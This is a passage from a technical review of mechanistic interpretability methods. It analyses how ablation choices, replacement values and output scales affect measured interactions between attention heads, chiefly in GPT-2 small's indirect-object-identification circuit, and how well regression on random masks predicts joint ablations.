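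| Head | Group | PIE | NIE | INT | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 | +1.43 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | +0.31 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | +0.481 | +0.113 | −0.368 | +0.30 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 | +0.60 |
| L5H5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 | +0.55 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 | −1.43 |

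L9H6 is the second most helpful of the 144 heads by denoising and the third most harmful by noising. Its main effect of +0.31 averages a large benefit and a moderate harm, so it is not an accurate measure of either.

Each ranking misses a different part of the circuit. The top 26 heads by NIE include all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, but not L9H6. The three name movers rank highest by PIE, but only one of those nine early heads is in the top 26. The early heads have almost no effect when restored one at a time, because the rest of the model is processing a prompt with no repeated name.

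The disagreement between NIE and PIE varies with the prompts and the model. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation across all heads is 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, singular or plural. On the IOI task, it is 0.919 if the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, and 0.509 with the pABC corruption. It falls to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium. On a task about completing a range of years, it is 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

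These correlations warrant some caution because they weight every head equally. In the IOI experiment, the heads ranked 32nd to 129th by PIE all have values between +0.006 and −0.012. Restoring any of these heads, which make up two thirds of the ranking, does almost nothing, and tiny differences determine their order. The changes among the leading heads are better evidence that the choice between noising and denoising matters.

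### Patching several components

Once a study patches several components together, they also interact with each other. Theorem 4.1 of Vaidvanathan and colleagues splits the total drop in output from noising a set C:

Y(none) − Y(C) equals the sum of the NIEs of the components in C plus the sum of xINT(T) over every group T of two or more components in C.

Here xINT(T) is the cross-component interaction. It equals the Möbius dividend with its sign reversed, because the theorem sums drops in output rather than outputs. In the three-head example, the dividend of −2.3 for A and B becomes a cross-interaction of +2.3. Apart from the signs, the theorem is the same as the earlier rule for recovering a run's output from its dividends.

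The same paper uses two opposite sign conventions, which are easy to confuse. INT is a second difference of outputs, so it is negative when two helpful parts back each other up. xINT is positive in that case because the joint drop is larger than the sum of the single drops.

The theorem also applies to the usual test of a circuit's faithfulness, in which a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how much performance remains. For the IOI circuit, that means ablating 118 heads together. The resulting change in performance includes 118 single effects, 6,903 pair interactions and all the interactions of larger groups. Ablating the heads one at a time measures only the 118 single effects.

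### The circuit and the rest

We can avoid most of these terms by treating the 26 heads of the circuit as one factor and the other 118 as a second. The entries below are drops in the logit difference relative to the intact model.

| | Other heads intact | Other heads ablated | Effect of ablating the other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | 1.44 | drop of 1.44 |
| Circuit ablated | 4.75 | 3.68 | rise of about 1.08 |

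Ablating all 144 heads does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd sentences can't explain the result. The cross-interaction is −2.52 (3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, apart from rounding).

The other heads' main effect, calculated earlier, is a drop of only 0.18 because the effects in the last column have opposite signs and largely cancel when averaged. The circuit's main effect is about 3.5, the average of 4.75 and 2.24. If all four runs count equally, the circuit's main effect accounts for 88 percent of the variance, the interaction for 11 percent and the main effect of the other heads for 0.2 percent.

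A faithfulness test uses only the top row of this table. It correctly shows that the intact circuit loses 1.44 without the other heads, but it does not show that those heads work against the task after the circuit fails. Researchers who want to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit also need the bottom row.

### Which heads interact

Vaidvanathan and colleagues then measured xINT for pairs of individual heads. For a pair, xINT is how much one head's NIE changes when the other head is already ablated.

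All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have negative values, from −0.004 to −0.503. The early heads supply information to the S-inhibition heads, so ablating a head of either kind reduces what the other can contribute. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a similar result from all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads, where the strongest cooperation was between an induction head and an S-inhibition head.

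All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive values, from +0.112 to +0.630, even though these heads are not backups for each other. Noising the negative name mover L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the otherwise intact model, but by only 0.62 when the S-inhibition head L8H6 is ablated. L10H7 therefore lowers the logit difference less without L8H6, which gives the pair the same sign as if L10H7 were a helpful head that raised it more.

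L10H7 also shows that INT and xINT can differ in direction. Ablating L8H6 halves the harm L10H7 does, but switching the rest of the model to the corrupted prompt increases it from 1.249 to 1.614. This is probably because denoising inserts the activation that L10H7 computed on the clean prompt, when L8H6 was working, whereas L10H7 recomputes its activation from poorer information when L8H6 is ablated in the clean run.

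The backup name movers are the hardest group to interpret because only some of them matter more once the three name movers are ablated. The table lists the NIE of all eight before and after that ablation.

| Backup head | INT (rest of the model) | xINT (three name movers) | NIE before | NIE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.368 | −0.015 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | +0.017 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
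| L9H0 | −0.100 | +0.009 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | +0.097 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | +0.260 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| L11H9 | +0.015 | +0.066 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| L9H7 | +0.181 | +0.028 | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| L11H2 | +0.002 | +0.596 | −0.36 | +0.24 |

The first four heads most resemble name movers in what they attend to and write. All four have negative INT, as we would expect of backups, but the first three don't respond when the name movers are ablated. L9H0 could hardly respond, because two of the name movers are in its own layer and the third is in the next one. L10H2 and L11H2 together account for four fifths of the summed interaction with the name movers, although neither behaves like a name mover. L11H2 has the largest interaction but an INT of almost exactly zero, so a researcher who used INT to screen for interactions would have discarded it.

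This result means that a few members of the group account for most of the pairwise effect. It is consistent with the earlier finding that the name movers and backups are far from additive as a group. Gong and colleagues found that a random set of the same size was roughly additive, so the non-additivity is specific to these heads. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their direct contribution to the output after the knockout, whereas NIE includes everything later components do in response.

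Part of what looks like backup for the name movers is the loss of an opposing effect, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, and this loss makes the name movers seem less important. Once the three name movers are ablated, L10H7 switches from harming the task by 1.25 to helping it by 0.27. Erramilli also found that the largest interaction was between the name movers and the negative name movers. With mean ablation, removing the two negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27, but removing them together with the name movers raised it by only 0.14.

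In a follow-up study, *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) isolate the name movers' contribution by stopping some later components from responding. When they first noised each group as a whole, the backups had a larger NIE (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). When they then averaged over runs that held various sets of downstream components at their clean values, the name movers had the larger NIE (1.16, against 0.60 for the backups).

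### How far the results extend

The detailed analysis of roles covers one 12-layer model and the circuit researchers know best. Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by function, partly by ablating whole groups, so INT could be compared with their groupings. In a model whose functions are spread more diffusely, the same numbers would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge this and regard INT as a way to guide a search over combinations, not replace it.

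Some evidence comes from a study of the early MLP layers in the same model, on the task about year ranges. Earlier researchers had described these layers mostly as a chain, which should produce negative cross-interactions. Most pairs fit that prediction, but MLP 1 and MLP 2 did not. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the output measure by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The joint effect is 0.216 larger than the sum of the separate effects, a positive interaction, so the two layers partly compensate for each other.

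*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested the IOI task in three models with about a billion parameters. In one of them, ablating heads that attend like name movers improved accuracy by 7 percentage points, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points and changed the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47. In another model, ablating the top five name movers alone lowered accuracy by 18 points. Conditional effects evidently occur outside GPT-2 small too, but the roles and signs found in GPT-2 small may not carry over to other models.

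INT also depends on the corrupted prompt. When the corruption only swaps the two names, INT nearly disappears and the two rankings agree. However, the NIE ranking then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second with the pABC corruption. Each prompt still repeats a name, so the activations of heads that detect repetition change little. A small INT can therefore mean that the experiment never varied the mechanism of interest. PIE and INT are undefined for mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, because no prompt produces the average activation and so there is no corresponding corrupted run. Other replacement values change the interactions differently.

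Noising is still useful in practice despite these distortions. *Slaying the Hydra* compares a new method that takes interactions into account with a plain ranking by signed NIE, across fifteen combinations of model and task. One score measures how much the task suffers when the top-ranked heads are removed, with more weight on small sets. The new method averaged 0.65 with one configuration per model, and NIE averaged 0.64. Tuning the method separately for each task raised its score to 0.67. The tuned version had a larger advantage when the score also penalised damage to other tasks, with 0.54 against 0.47 for NIE. This evidence suggests that single-component noising is hard to beat for finding a set of heads that matters, even though its score for a given head, such as L9H6, can have the opposite sign from the head's effect on the corrupted prompt.

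## How do the replacement value and the output measure change the interactions?

An intact head has one activation on a given prompt, but the experimenter must choose the value that replaces it under ablation. That value defines the second level of the factor. The experimenter also chooses the scale on which to record the output. Either choice can change the size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, even when the network and the masks stay the same.

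### What "ablated" can mean

| Replacement | Value inserted | What the comparison with the intact run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | loss of everything the component writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt |
| Mean | the average activation over a chosen set of prompts | loss of whatever differs between those prompts |
| Resampled | the activation from a random other prompt | the same loss, plus the effect of information from the wrong prompt |
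| Counterfactual | the activation from a matched second prompt | the effect of the difference between the two prompts |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the lowest loss | the least damage any replacement can do if it ignores the prompt |

Zero is the hardest replacement value to justify, although it is the easiest to use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for an activation. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every prompt, later layers learned to work with that vector present, and zeroing the head removes it.

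Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts information that makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or that contradicts what the intact components pass on. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the full model's. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. Any damage beyond this minimum must therefore come from spoofing.

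By this standard, most of the damage in ordinary ablations comes from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation caused 11 percent as much loss as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Zero ablation's ranking of components by importance also matched counterfactual ablation's least closely, with a rank correlation of 0.59, against 0.91 for optimal ablation.

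Optimal ablation is hard to use in a factorial experiment because the best constants depend on what else is ablated. Li and Janson note that this is a practical problem when searching for circuits by testing one candidate after another. In a two-by-two table, refitting the constants for the joint run means that A is replaced by one vector when B is intact and another when B is ablated, so A no longer has two fixed levels. Refitting can only lower the joint loss, which makes the two components look less like backups for each other. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead learns one vector per component in advance, starting from the mean, and reuses it throughout the circuit search. This keeps the levels fixed, but the joint ablations are no longer optimal and may include spoofing.

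### One pair of heads, three interactions

A small invented example shows how the interaction can depend on the replacement value. Heads A and B each output one number, and a later component adds the product of the two numbers to the logit difference. On half of the prompts, A outputs 3 and B outputs 0. On the other half, A outputs 1 and B outputs −2. A's average output is therefore 2, and B's is −1.

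| Ablated heads | Zero | Mean | Resampled, separate prompts | Resampled, shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| both | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Zero ablation suggests that each head hurts the task and that the two have a negative interaction. Mean ablation reverses both conclusions. For any constants c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the interaction averaged over prompts is

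Cov(a, b) + (μ<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>)(μ<sub>B</sub> − c<sub>B</sub>),

where a and b are the heads' activations and μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub> are their averages. Mean ablation removes the second term and leaves the covariance, which is 1. Zero ablation adds 2 × (−1) = −2. Resampling both heads from the same prompt doubles the covariance, since the replacements vary together just as the originals did. Mean ablation and separate resampling agree here only because the output is linear in each activation when the other is fixed, which a real network does not guarantee.

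Different replacement values give similar results in some experiments on real models and different results in others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) knocked out the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means, with standard deviations of about 6. But the joint effect of five heads is the sum of 5 single effects and 26 interactions, so similar totals don't show that the interactions are similar.

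*Circuit Condensation* (2026) looked for circuits by replacing everything outside them with activations from a corrupted prompt. When the replacements were mean activations instead, circuits for completing docstrings scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The paper describes this as consistent with sensitivity growing as more connections are ablated, which is plausible because replacing more connections creates more combinations of replacement values that could conflict.

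The replacement value can also determine whether an experiment detects an effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from one range of inputs had a small advantage on that range. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampled activations and in none with means, and it vanished with zeros. The result for zeros is weak evidence, however, because zeroing reduced accuracy in these tests to 0.02 or less in all models with at least 410 million parameters, which left almost no room for an advantage to appear.

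Zeroing can make an unimportant set of heads look sufficient. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that preserved accuracy well when the other heads were zeroed, although zeroing the set itself did much less damage than zeroing the circuit. The paper's explanation is that the heads were redundant, or that zeroing the others removed some that interfered with the task.

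### Swapping and zeroing the same component

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) use the gap between two replacements as a measurement. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, treats each layer's attention heads as one group and its MLP as another, which gives 24 groups in GPT-2 small and 56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They replace each group's activation at the last token of a prompt in two ways. A swap inserts the group's activation from a donor prompt, and a deletion inserts zeros. The donor is one of the ten prompts most similar in logit difference and in how much each layer contributes directly to the logits. This matching is meant to keep the swapped activation realistic while its content differs.

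The two indices have the same form:

ST<sub>swap</sub> = average of (Y − Y<sub>swap</sub>)² / (2 Var(Y))

ST<sub>zero</sub> = average of (Y − Y<sub>zero</sub>)² / (2 Var(Y))

Here Y is the logit difference of the intact model, and its variance is taken across prompts. The 2 comes from the theory of total Sobol' indices. If we redraw one input independently and hold the rest fixed, the old and new outputs are two draws with the same variance, so their average squared difference is twice that variance.

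The signed difference is δ = ST<sub>swap</sub> − ST<sub>zero</sub>. Guo and colleagues interpret a positive δ as a sign that the group carries content, since the wrong content does more harm than none, and a negative δ as a sign that the computation depends more on the group's presence than on its particular content.

Their Proposition 1 limits how far the swap index can be from an ideal Sobol' index, which would require independent components:

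error ≤ (16Bε<sub>int</sub> + 3ε<sub>dep</sub>) / v<sub>0</sub>.

B bounds the size of the outputs, and v<sub>0</sub> is a lower bound on the ideal variance. The fidelity term ε<sub>int</sub> measures how far a swap is from an exact redraw of the component. The dependence term ε<sub>dep</sub> measures how far the activations are from independence, and matching donors doesn't remove it. Using a finite number of prompt pairs adds sampling error.

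The bound held in all 16 retained settings of a small simulation, but it is loose. If B is 5 and v<sub>0</sub> is 4, a fidelity error of only 0.05 allows an error of 1 in the index, which is the whole range of the ideal index. Guo and colleagues therefore use a simpler check. An ideal index can't exceed 1, so they treat any estimate above 1 as a warning and don't interpret that group.

The warning appeared for 3 of 72 combinations of group and task in GPT-2 small, all in the first layer. In one induction task, where the model must continue a repeated pattern, swapping the first MLP moved the correct word from rank 1 to rank 3,408. But the warning can have a harmless cause. Suppose one head adds +2 or −2 to the logit difference and a second head always cancels half of it, so the output is +1 or −1. Swapping the first head with a random donor changes the output by 0 or 4, and its index is 8/2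 = 4. This network is additive and nothing in it malfunctions. The index exceeds 1 because the two heads oppose each other, as heads in GPT-2 small often do.

### The first MLP and factual recall

Guo and colleagues ran 500 matched pairs each for factual recall, IOI and induction. On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP ranked 1st of 24 groups by the swap index, but 9th by zero ablation, 11th by its direct contribution to the logits and 13th by a gradient-based approximation. In one example, the model completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Inserting the first MLP's activation from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from rank 1 to rank 95.

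To find out what information the MLP carries, they controlled which facts the donor shared with the original prompt. They used the CounterFact dataset, which combines subjects such as a company with relations such as "is owned by". Each condition had 141 pairs.

| Donor prompt | Swap index, first MLP | Swap index, attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
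| same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| same relation, different subject | 0.081 | little change from 0.067 |

The first MLP thus mainly carries the relation, while the attention heads in layer 9 mainly carry the subject. Guo and colleagues assume an additive model, in which each index is the sum of a separate part for each thing that differs, plus a residual. Under this model, for the first MLP, the relation accounts for 0.133, the subject for 0.042 and the residual for 0.039.

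The finding for the first MLP is probably less surprising than it sounds. The intervention is at the last token, and only one attention layer comes before this MLP, so its output there must depend heavily on the last word. Prompts for different relations often end in different words, such as "by" and "in", so the swap may partly replace information about one last word with information about another.

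It is also unclear whether swapping causes the difference in rankings. In their pruning experiment, Guo and colleagues rank groups under zero ablation by the average signed drop in the logit difference, so gains on some prompts cancel losses on others. The swap index squares each change, which prevents this cancellation. In an appendix, they report that the first MLP also ranks 1st by the squared index under mean ablation. According to a table caption there, it also ranks 1st by that index under zero ablation, although it ranks 9th in the main text. Squaring may therefore explain much of the jump from 9th to 1st.

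Matching the donors made little difference either. In the main comparison, the first MLP's index was 0.181 with matched donors, 0.202 with random ones and 0.196 with donors from the IOI task.

### What the two indices can't show

The zero index has the form of a Sobol' index, but dividing by 2 is unjustified because zero is a fixed value, not a second draw from the activation's distribution. Suppose a head adds +1 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and −1 on the others, and no later component responds to it. Zeroing the head always changes the output by 1, so the average squared change is 1. Swapping in a random donor's activation changes the output by 0 half of the time and by 2 the other half, so the average squared change is 2. δ is therefore positive even though nothing in the network reacts to wrong content.

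The same factor appears in Proposition 4 of Guo and colleagues. For a group with a roughly linear effect, the swap index is about C/Var(Y) and the zero index is about (C + N)/(2 Var(Y)), where C is the variance of the part that differs between prompts and N is the average square of the constant part's effect. So a positive δ means only that C is larger than N. Guo and colleagues also found a positive difference when they used means instead of zeros, +0.067 for the first MLP. But mean ablation of a linear group gives C/(2 Var(Y)), half the swap index, so the difference would be positive for any such group that varies between prompts.

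Under the linear approximation, the swap index can be at most twice the zero index. The observed ratio was 2.31 for the first MLP in GPT-2 small, where the excess over two could be sampling error, and 5.37 for the first MLP in Qwen. The Qwen ratio suggests that later layers are disrupted by foreign content, and it supports the original interpretation better than the sign of δ does. When Guo and colleagues swapped the first MLP in GPT-2 small and held the late layers at their normal outputs, 82 percent of the squared change disappeared, so most of the swap's effect in that model also passes through later components.

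Roles also vary by task. On IOI, δ was −0.122 for the first MLP and +0.446 for the attention heads in layer 9. In Qwen, the first attention layer had the largest swap effect of any group on factual recall, and its δ was strongly negative.

Neither index can identify which components interact, because a large total index could come from one strong partner, many weak ones or none. This limitation mattered in the pruning experiment, where keeping only the two top-ranked groups and zeroing the other 22 preserved 78.5 percent of the logit difference on factual recall, but keeping the top four preserved only 50.2 percent. The two added groups evidently reduced the logit difference when combined with the top two, an effect that could not be predicted from their individual indices.

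Testing a pair of components, A and B, requires a run that swaps both. Suppose Y is the original output, and Y<sub>A</sub>, Y<sub>B</sub> and Y<sub>AB</sub> are the outputs after swapping A, B and both. If the components and their replacements are independent, the pair's superset index is the average of (Y − Y<sub>A</sub> − Y<sub>B</sub> + Y<sub>AB</sub>)², divided by 4 Var(Y).

### The output scale

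Suppose that ablating either of two heads lowers the logit difference by 2, whatever the state of the other, so their effects add exactly. We can convert each logit difference x into the probability of the right name, counting only the two names, with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). The table shows these probabilities for an easy prompt and for a harder one whose logit difference before ablation is 4 lower.

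| Ablated heads | Easy: logit difference | Easy: probability | Hard: logit difference | Hard: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A | 2 | 0.881 | −2 | 0.119 |
| B | 2 | 0.881 | −2 | 0.119 |
| both | 0 | 0.500 | −4 | 0.018 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.28 | 0 | +0.28 |

Measured by probability, the heads look like backups for each other on the easy prompt, but on the hard one the output seems to depend on having both. The curve that turns logits into probabilities is flat at both ends, so removing one head barely lowers the probability on the easy prompt, and removing the second as well barely lowers it further on the hard one. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of the same effect for single components, where adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

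Accuracy is an even cruder measure. If an answer counts as right when the logit difference is above zero, the easy prompt gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, an interaction of −1. Accuracy can also hit a floor. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) zeroed a few heads of a small reasoning model, and the model's scores on all four benchmarks fell to 0.00.

Li and Janson compare circuits using a loss that measures the divergence between two sets of predictions. This loss has the opposite problem to a floor, because it grows faster than the change in the logits. For the two names on the easy prompt, ablating either head alone gives a loss of 0.07, and ablating both gives 0.60. An ANOVA of these losses would find a strong interaction between the heads, even though their effects on the logit difference add exactly.

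### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Statisticians call an interaction removable if some strictly increasing transformation of the output makes the effects additive. The −0.28 interaction on the easy prompt is removable because converting the probabilities back to logits eliminates it.

Much larger interactions can be removable too. In the running example, A and B have an interaction of −2.3 with C intact. If we relabel the four outputs it is computed from (1.0, 3.5, 3.8 and 4.0) as 0, 1, 2 and 3, their order stays the same and the interaction becomes 0 − 1 − 2 + 3 = 0. But on the new scale, the step from 3.8 to 4.0 is as large as the step from 1.0 to 3.5. Nothing about the network justifies that, so a removable interaction can still be important.

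A crossover is an interaction in which the direction of one component's effect depends on the state of another. For example, ablating A might lower the output when B is intact and raise it when B is ablated. Additive effects would have the same sign in both states, and no increasing transformation of the output can make these signs match, because it preserves the order of the outputs. Such a transformation also can't remove an interaction in which an effect is exactly zero in one state and nonzero in the other. This happens when two heads can replace each other perfectly, since ablating one changes the output only if the other is also ablated.

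With three or more components, the ranking of components by damage can also cross over. In the running example, ablating C does more damage than ablating A when B is intact (the output falls to 2.0 rather than 3.5), but less when B is ablated (1.9 rather than 1.0). Because of this reversal, no increasing transformation of the output makes the table additive, even though ablating any one component always lowers the output.

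Ablating the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit hurts the task when the circuit is intact and helps it when the circuit is ablated, which is a real crossover. But these effects are averages over prompts, and the argument about order strictly applies only to one prompt at a time. An ablation could raise the average logit difference through large gains on a few prompts while lowering the average probability through small losses on most. The rise with the circuit ablated is fairly safe from this objection because it occurred on the great majority of prompt pairs.

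For removable interactions, the choice of scale needs a reason. A good reason to use the logit difference is that, apart from the final normalisation, it is linear in what the components add to the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a component can therefore easily change the logit difference by a fixed amount, but can't easily do the same to a probability. Interactions in the logit difference also have a clear source, because they vanish when every later component and the final scaling are frozen, while interactions in probabilities would remain.

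The logit difference still has a weakness, because it rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. On a corrupted prompt, the model often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can push its predictions towards uniform, which raises the logit difference and looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately and computing several measures from the same runs, which takes almost no compute compared with the forward passes.

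## Can main effects predict what happens when many components are ablated together?

Measuring every combination of ablations is already impractical for a circuit of 26 heads, and some studies test tens of thousands of components. A common shortcut is to run a sample of random masks, fit a sum of single-component effects to the results, and use that sum to predict the results of other masks. The sum contains no interactions, so its prediction errors give some indication of how much interactions matter.

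### Regression on random masks

The researcher runs a factorial experiment with randomly drawn masks, for example ablating each component with probability 0.1, and records the output of each run. The researcher then uses least squares to fit a linear model to the outputs, with a constant and one coefficient per component. If each component is ablated independently of the others, its coefficient approaches its main effect under that mask distribution as the number of runs grows, because the states of the other components have the same distribution whether this one is ablated or intact.

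For the three-head example, we can calculate how well such predictions would do with unlimited runs. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true outputs when new masks ablate each head with probability 0.1 or 0.5.

| Source of the coefficients | New masks, p = 0.1 | New masks, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablations of the intact model | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Regression on masks with p = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
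| Regression on masks with p = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Single ablations predict almost as accurately as the best regression when few heads are ablated, but much less accurately than it when half of the heads are. Each regression predicts best on the kind of mask it was fitted on.

All three sets of coefficients predict that ablating A and B does less damage than ablating any other pair, but it actually does the most. The correlation of 0.89 is high despite this serious error, in large part because masks with more ablated heads have lower outputs.

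### Thousands of filters at once

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, applied this method to image classifiers and called it COAR (component attribution via regression). They ablated components by setting their weights to zero. For each image, they fitted a separate regression to predict the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

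| Network and image collection | Components | Ablated per run | Runs | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 convolutional filters | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 convolutional filters | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

On new masks that ablated 5 percent of the ResNet-50's filters, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for adding up the effects of single ablations. COAR used more runs, but that doesn't explain the difference, because it still did better with a fifth of them, which is fewer than the 22,720 runs that single ablations need.

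The 0.34 is evidence of interactions, because a forward pass on a fixed image has no sampling error. If the network were additive, single-filter effects would predict every joint ablation perfectly, apart from rounding. Ablating even 5 percent of the filters removes 1,136 at once, so a filter's effect can easily differ from its effect in the intact model.

Predictions get gradually worse as more filters are ablated. Coefficients from CIFAR-10 runs that ablated 10 percent of the filters gave a correlation of 0.74 on new masks of the same size, 0.70 on masks that ablated 12.5 percent, and 0.68 at 15 percent. For the ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues also found that coefficients fitted at 5 percent predicted small ablations better than coefficients fitted at 10 percent, but predicted large ablations worse, as in the three-head example.

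Main effects predict well over a wider range of ablated shares when the intervention is gentler. Halving the filters' activations in the ResNet-18, instead of zeroing them, kept the correlation above 0.75 for most ablated shares between 1 and 40 percent. This suggests that the failure of additivity depends on how far the network moves from its normal state as well as on how many components a mask includes.

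Language models gave similar results. For GPT-2, with 64,512 weight vectors as components and short stories as inputs, the correlation was 0.89 when masks ablated 1 percent of the vectors and 0.83 at 5 percent. For Phi-2, on yes/no questions about a passage, it was 0.66 and 0.58. Weight vectors are much smaller than attention heads, and zeroing scattered ones leaves most heads partly working, so we can't infer from the GPT-2 figures how well main effects would predict the effect of removing whole heads.

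Shah and colleagues also used the coefficients to choose filters whose removal would change a model in a particular way. Ablating eight filters of the ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 percent, while its overall accuracy held steady. In a ResNet-18 they had trained to label any picture with a small blue square as an aeroplane, ablating 25 filters raised accuracy on pictures with the square from 37 to 84 percent. Main effects are evidently good enough to find small sets of filters with a large joint effect. This is easier than predicting the size of the effect, since the researchers could try sets of different sizes and keep one that worked.

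### What a correlation of 0.65 leaves open

A correlation of 0.65 means that the estimated main effects explain 42 percent of the variance (0.65 squared). The true main effects would explain more, because the regression estimated 22,720 coefficients from 100,000 runs, and errors in these estimates lower the correlation. Interactions therefore account for less than the remaining 58 percent.

We can roughly calculate how much they matter. In ordinary least squares with N components and m runs, estimation errors add a variance to the predictions of about N/(m − N) times the variance that main effects can't explain. For the ResNet-50, this ratio is 0.29. If main effects explained 53 percent of the variance and interactions 47 percent, the expected correlation would be

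0.53 / √(0.53 + 0.29 × 0.47) = 0.65.

So the share of interactions could be 47 percent rather than 58. This calculation treats interactions as random noise and ignores differences between images. Still, it predicts that using a fifth of the runs should lower the ResNet-18's correlation from 0.70 to about 0.63, close to the 0.65 that Shah and colleagues observed. Estimation error should matter more for the vision transformer, which had even fewer runs per component. More runs would reduce this error, and Shah and colleagues say that choosing the masks more carefully might make the method more efficient.

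A correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions have the right scale. It would still be 1 if every predicted drop were half the size of the real one. Because all masks in a test ablate the same number of components, the correlations measure only how well COAR distinguishes more harmful sets from less harmful ones of the same size.

Ablating the same number of filters in every run also affects the coefficients, because the runs then determine only the differences between filters' effects, not the effect of any one filter. The same happens with heads when every run ablates exactly 13 of 26.

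### Additive fits for attention heads

Later studies have used far fewer runs to find a few important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* fits a regression to between 100 and 400 runs of Llama-3.1-8B, each with a random mask over the model's 1,024 heads. Least squares has no unique solution when there are more unknowns than runs, so the study uses LASSO, which adds a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The study assumes that few heads matter for a given task and treats interactions as noise.

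The study compares this approach with two searches that ablate heads directly. A single sweep ablates each head alone and picks the five whose removal hurts performance most. A greedy search removes the head whose loss hurts most, retests the others with that head gone, and repeats until it has removed five. The table gives the drop in performance, in percentage points, after ablating each method's five heads.

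| Task | Greedy search (5,120 runs) | Single sweep (1,024 runs) | Random masks (100 or 200 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

The greedy search does more damage than the single sweep on every task, as we would expect if some heads matter more once others are gone. Selection by random masks does nearly as much damage as the greedy search on swearing, where the single sweep misses something important, but it does the least damage of the three on rhyming. Differences of a few points mean little, since the drops after random-mask selection varied by about 4 to 7 points between repetitions with this model.

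On school maths, two heads account for 35 points of the drop, so a regression that finds them will look successful even if it estimates the other heads poorly, as it often does. With 300 masks, the regression recovered on average only 53 percent of the single sweep's top five heads.

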